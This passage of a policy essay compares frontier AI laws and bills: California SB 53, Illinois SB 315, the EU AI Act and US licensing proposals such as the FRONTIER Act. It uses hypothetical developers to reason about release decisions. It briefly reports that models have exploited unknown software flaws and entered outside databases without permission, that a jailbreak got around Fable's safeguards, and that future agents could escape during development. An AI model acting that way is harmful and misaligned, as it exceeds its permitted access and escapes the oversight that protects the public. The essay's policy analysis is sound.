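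The Carnegie report was published more than ten months after SB 53 took effect. Its summary mentions no penalties and treats several basic choices as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also notes that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, such as models that exploit unknown software flaws and get into outside databases without permission. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and urges California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

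SB 53 doesn't forbid dangerous releases, but a published assessment, like Ash's written estimate, could later become evidence against the developer. That gives companies a reason to word their assessments vaguely.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, which California left out of SB 53.

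The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It covers the same violations as California's law, plus failing to have an audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From January 2027, they also need a disclosure statement like New York's before deploying a frontier model.

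An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes the audits in detail and starts them in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework.

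The audit should make it harder for a developer to claim that it ran tests it had skipped. But the auditor checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, not whether the model is safe. Cedar ran all its tests, so it could pass the audit and still have no idea how likely a disaster was.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some developers to show that their systems are acceptable before selling them. It applies its strictest ordinary rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model would not apply to this part of the Act.

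Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must manage the risks until it can judge the remaining ones acceptable, and must test the system against thresholds it set in advance. The system must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. If a regulator asks with good reason, the provider must show that the system complies, which puts much of the burden of proof on the provider.

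The assessment is less strict than it sounds. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. AI in medical devices usually needs approval from an independent body, as the devices themselves do. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, and the provider chooses the thresholds for its tests, which a regulator can challenge.

A provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Using AI in a way that the Act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people into seriously harming themselves, can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent. Giving regulators false information can cost €7.5 million or 1 percent. (Smaller companies pay the lower of the two figures in each case.)

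A regulator can impose these fines even if nobody is injured, but it must consider any damage when setting the amount, so South would probably pay more than North for the same violation. Duff reached a similar result for careless drivers. The new Product Liability Directive separately covers compensation for victims.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that would help companies show compliance were not ready, and amendments in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt until their providers significantly change the design, which gives companies a reason to release early.

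### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act does not class a model like Mythos 5.2 as high-risk merely because someone could use it in a hospital. It has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They don't need a conformity assessment or anyone's permission to release them.

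These duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its turnover, but only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Because the rule is triggered by deployment and requires fault, it belongs in the same part of the grid as reckless endangerment. The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model and demand that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it.

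The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so a fine by the end of that year would have required a very fast investigation.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must set criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty about the model and the tests. They may release a model only if they find that its risks meet those criteria.

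The main provisions on release compare as follows.

| Law | What makes a release unlawful | Maximum penalty if nobody is hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if the threat is imminent |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | Missing report or disclosure statement, or breach of the framework | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
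| California SB 53 | Missing report or breach of the framework | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Missing report or disclosure statement, or breach of the framework | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No conformity assessment, or failure to meet the requirements | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Failure to evaluate the model or mitigate its risks, through intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

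### Would Cedar's release break any of these laws?

No American state penalises a developer for releasing a model it cannot show to be safe. In California, Cedar could report that it had run every available test and still had no estimate of the worst risk, then lawfully release the model unless its own framework ruled that out. Even Ash could publish its estimate of a 1 percent chance of disaster and release its model. The amended New York law and the Illinois law would treat both firms the same way, unless Congress or the White House overrides the state laws first.

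Europe's rules for high-risk systems come closest to such a penalty. Suppose Cedar sells its model as a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Once the rules apply in December 2027, Cedar will have to show that the remaining risks to patients are acceptable. If it can't, selling the tool will be unlawful even if every patient is treated correctly. A developer also has the best chance of collecting that evidence for a narrow use like this one.

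If Cedar releases the same model for general use, the AI Act requires it to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks, but not to prove that the model is safe. Cedar could argue that it did everything current methods allow. That defence would be harder if Cedar had signed the code of practice, because it would have promised not to release a model unless it judged the risks acceptable after allowing for its own uncertainty. The Commission could use a breach of the code as evidence that Cedar was negligent, although the breach would not itself violate the Act.

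## US proposals to license or block frontier AI models

No US state requires developers to seek permission before releasing a model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the idea of a federal licence dates from 2023, when OpenAI publicly argued for one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, examined the idea that year.

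Anderljung and colleagues thought frontier models needed their own rules for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. They wanted the rules to cover any model that could be severely dangerous, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will be. A developer would therefore come under the rules before anyone had found a danger.

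They listed a licence for deployment, and perhaps for development too, as one option, but did not settle on it. Another option was a regulator with the power to punish breaches of safety standards.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license companies that build models like GPT-4. Under their framework, released through Blumenthal's office, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents to qualify. Those conditions concern what a company does, so Cedar, the developer that ran every available test, could have met them without knowing how likely a disaster was.

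The politics then turned against licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to take the more modest step of making developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk.

### Tests that nobody has to pass

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would bar developers from deploying such a model unless they took part in the programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, even if nobody was hurt.

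The offence is avoiding the programme. Nobody has to prove that a model is safe, and a bad result would not by itself stop a release. If the department confirmed Ash's estimate of a 1 percent chance of disaster, Ash could still release the model.

The bill defers the decision on licensing. Under the text that Congress.wiki reproduces, the department would use its test results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, which could include certification and licences. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis from a research institute that worries about superintelligence, gives the deadline as 360 days. Testing before setting rules answers Anthropic's complaint about SB 1047, that officials would be writing standards before anyone knew which precautions worked. But the department could learn that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to stop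 it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

A June 2026 blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, has a similar gap. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. In a markup of the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result. Under the 1938 US drug law, a drug was also approved if officials did not act by the deadline, but they could at least refuse it before then. The institute thinks the rule would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep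 up with every release.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the inspectors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. It replaced a June draft called the Great American AI Act.

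The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor and register |
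| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The verifier, an "independent verification organization", is a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. Auditors would have much the same job as in Illinois, but a verifier must judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It reports at least every six months and covers models that the developer uses only internally.

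If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The developer must send the opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the original report.

A developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or misrepresents the outcome faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation, so a company could receive a damning report, answer it on time, publish a summary and keep selling the model. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) similarly criticises the bill for never requiring anyone, public or private, to decide before launch whether to block a model.

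The bill puts the pressure on the verifier instead. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives it a good reason to be frank, but the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits. A victim could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Holding verifiers accountable therefore depends almost entirely on the Commerce Department's willingness to revoke licences.

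### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In the simplest case, with a benefit worth B and a possible disaster costing H, the model passes if the probability of disaster is below

B / H

If B is $10 billion and H is $1 trillion, the limit is 1 percent. To apply it, a verifier needs only enough evidence to tell whether the model's chance of causing the harm is above or below 1 percent, not an exact estimate. That may be feasible for many models, but it isn't for Cedar's, because nobody there could say whether the chance was zero or 10 percent.

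The limit on risk also rises with the benefit. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass even with a 10 percent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. Officials approve dangerous drugs on similar reasoning, but the patients who take those risks also hope to get better. With an AI model, the developer and its customers could get most of the benefit while strangers bore much of the risk. Hansson would allow this only as part of a fair exchange.

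More oddly, the standard doesn't require cheap precautions. If the $10 billion model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the model would pass easily. If a $5 million safeguard would halve that risk, leaving it out would add $500 million in expected harm to other people, yet the model would still pass. An ordinary negligence court would ask about the safeguard first. A verifier could recommend the safeguard but would have no clear ground in the statute for insisting on it.

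The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon in ways not publicly available, engaged in a cyberattack or conduct like murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An accident in which South's model shut down the hospital network and killed 12 patients would fall below the threshold, as would separate incidents at 60 hospitals that killed one patient each.

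A threshold of this kind keeps officials from having to deal with everyday accidents, which tort law handles fairly well. The word "foreseeable" is more of a problem. Cedar's engineers can foresee that something might go wrong in a way no test covers, but it is unclear whether a court would call that a foreseeable risk or just an admission that they don't know what could go wrong.

### Ten years in prison for defying an order

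Section 8 gives the secretary of commerce a power to block models. The secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This applies to developers in all three tiers, and the process runs as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
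2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of that request, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. Each renewal, for up to 90 more days, needs a new finding on the facts at that time.

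One set of findings can stop a model for at most 135 days. A court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. On that reading, the secretary could block Ash's model as soon as Ash published its 1 percent estimate, at least if the possible deaths exceeded 50. But the secretary would probably need to show that a disaster was approaching to persuade a judge. Cedar's model would be harder to block, because the government has the burden of proof and nobody has evidence either way.

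Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. These are by far the heaviest penalties in the bill, and neither applies to the original decision to release. Suppose Ash releases its model, truthfully reports the 1 percent estimate and sells the model for a month before the secretary issues an order. It owes nothing for that month. If it ignores the order for another month, it could owe $300 million and its managers could go to prison, even though the model was equally dangerous in both months.

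An order is much clearer than the "unreasonable risk" standard in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, because a company that has received one knows exactly what it may not do. People who continue despite the order are also easy to blame, because they can no longer claim ignorance.

The weakness is that federal officials must notice the danger before they can issue an order. South's model did its damage before they had a reason to issue one. An order can also come too late for a downloadable model, because Section 8 does not bind a stranger who has already saved a copy. The section covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them.

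A competing proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, needs no order. The July 2026 bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the largest developers to keep the means to shut their systems down. Lieu's office quotes a supporter who compares this to the brakes on a car. An inspector could test a shutdown mechanism much more easily than a model's safety, but the mechanism too is useless once outsiders have copies of the model.

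### The White House blocks a release

The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to cooperate with the government voluntarily. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

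Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. Export controls normally restrict sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners, but these cut off public access everywhere. Sexton says the controls followed a report from another company, not a systematic evaluation. The company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and had told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the controls without explaining why, or what had changed to make the model safe.

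The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only as a limited preview, to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but officials had asked for the limited preview. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licence in practice. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it.

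The description seems fair, because officials decided whether a model could be released and didn't need an injury to act. But the arrangement lacked nearly everything else that makes a licence a law. Congress had not passed it, and a developer couldn't look up the standard or find out who had to prove what. Anthropic could not have known on 11 June what evidence would have kept Fable available on 12 June. The episode therefore supports two opposite lessons about licensing. It shows that even an administration hostile to regulation wanted the power to stop a release once it was worried enough, and that officials can easily use that power without giving reasons.

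The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the export order. Its exclusivity clause covers only actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could say they issued the order because of concerns about foreign access to a sensitive technology, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

### Proof on request, and three bills in December

In September, senators discussed a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The secretary could also send in government auditors. Negotiators were considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release.

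This plan would put the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer would only have to prove that it took reasonable care. Cedar could do that by handing over the records of every test it ran, and the secretary would have no grounds to object unless "reasonable" came to include waiting to deploy. Birch could not, because it skipped the tests, and the secretary could find that out without waiting for an accident.

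*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that Trump said existing powers were enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations had written to senators on 16 September asking for more than a duty of care. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations before any deployment, including internal use by the developer.

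Proposals with those features arrived within weeks. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who is not formally attached to the new version.

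*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. MONITOR is a true licensing law that would require developers to get approval before each release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would hold models to federal standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards.

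| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | Can the government stop the release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Join the federal testing programme | Only if the developer stays outside the programme |
| June 2026 blueprint | Submit to a federal evaluation | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish a report on the model by the time of release | Yes, if the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
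| Senate talks, September 2026 | Prove reasonable care, if asked | Perhaps, with courts involved |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Pass government tests and meet federal standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Get approval | Yes, by withholding approval |

Testing before internal use matters if Cohen and colleagues are right that some future agents could escape during development. SAFE is the only one of these bills that also addresses the pace of progress. Under it, CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

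Bills that don't pass will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, the White House has kept making demands without a statute. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Arbitrary power

Events in June made the worry about arbitrary power concrete. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Nobody would know about either decision if the process were secret.

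Sexton notices a milder version of the problem. The government treated GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 very differently although they had similar capabilities, and the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over a defence contract. He can't show that the quarrel influenced the decision, but because the government published no reasons, neither Anthropic nor the public could rule it out.

The Center for American Progress and Sexton both conclude that Congress should set out in statute the power to license or block frontier models. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Sexton wants mandatory review before release, with decisions that expire and can be reversed.

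An opponent of licensing can reply that a statute would make the power permanent and give every later president a respectable way to use it. Section 8 of the July bill partly supports this objection. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a model could be off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the reasons. That is long enough to matter in an election or a product race. But the secretary would have to tell Congress within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, protections Anthropic did not have in June.

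A licence is easier to abuse than an emergency order. An official who wants to hurt a company with an order has to sign a finding and defend it, but under a licence the official can simply not reply. Frances Kelsey protected many American families from thalidomide by keeping its application open, and a vindictive regulator could use the same method. Treating silence as approval after a deadline would prevent this, but, like the 1938 drug law, it would let a product through because the regulator hadn't acted in time. It may be better to require the regulator, by a deadline, to either approve the model or publish reasons for refusing, which the company could appeal in court.

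Another proposed solution is to put private verifiers between the White House and the developer. Sexton sees the appeal but warns that they could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a political appointee would still decide whether to block a model.

### Small firms, foreign rivals and open models

Approval costs money, and established companies can afford it more easily. A $20 million application would be 0.2 percent of a $10 billion development budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. A company that already has approval may then welcome rules that keep competitors out. This is one reason to be suspicious when a leading developer calls for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023.

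The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, defined as those with both high enough spending and high enough revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product to sell would therefore not need a framework, an auditor or a verifier, however powerful its model. It would only have to publish a report and disclose incidents. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's 10²⁶ computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would escape the bill entirely, including its emergency orders.

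If American companies wait for approval and Chinese ones don't, users may switch to Chinese models, and refusing a licence then protects nobody for long. This objection is strongest for models that anyone can download, because no American regulator can withdraw one that a foreign company has published. A licence can still help by delaying a model's release. Suppose a model is good at breaking into computer systems and a foreign, downloadable equivalent will appear in six months. Holding the American model back gives defenders six months to repair those systems, provided they can use it to find the flaws. Sexton proposes something like this, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get each model first. A delay like this helps less against biological weapons, because six months is too little time to prepare for most new pathogens.

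A check before release is most valuable for American open models because it is the last one, but blocking their release also does the most harm to outside researchers and small firms.

### Approval without an agreed test

AI has no equivalent of the controlled trials that drug regulators rely on. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the FRONTIER Act, admits that researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

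The article uses this as an argument for licensing verifiers. Only a few small groups, such as METR, now do strong independent work, and they depend on whatever access developers grant them. If the law made the largest companies pay for verification, more money and talent would go into developing the science it still lacks. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise prefers verification to technical standards fixed in a statute, because the best methods will change. The history of the M85 supports him, since a fixed limit on duds works only if the test used to measure them is reliable.

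Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do assessments first and hand them over gradually, if at all, because a private market for assessments doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent. CAISI, whose budget is $15 million, would need far more money for this work. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year.

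Neither route settles how an official should decide Cedar's application. Funding may produce better tests in a few years, but Cedar wants a decision now. If the law requires proof of safety, the official would have to refuse, however much good the model would do. If the law requires only the best available tests, the official would approve the application, and the approval may reassure people more than it should.

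Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and concludes that oversight has to continue after release. An official who agreed could permit Cedar to serve a few vetted customers, with no downloads, and widen the permission in stages, as California does with driverless cars. But if the failure that worries Cedar's engineers is rare, the official would learn very little from a year without trouble among a few customers.
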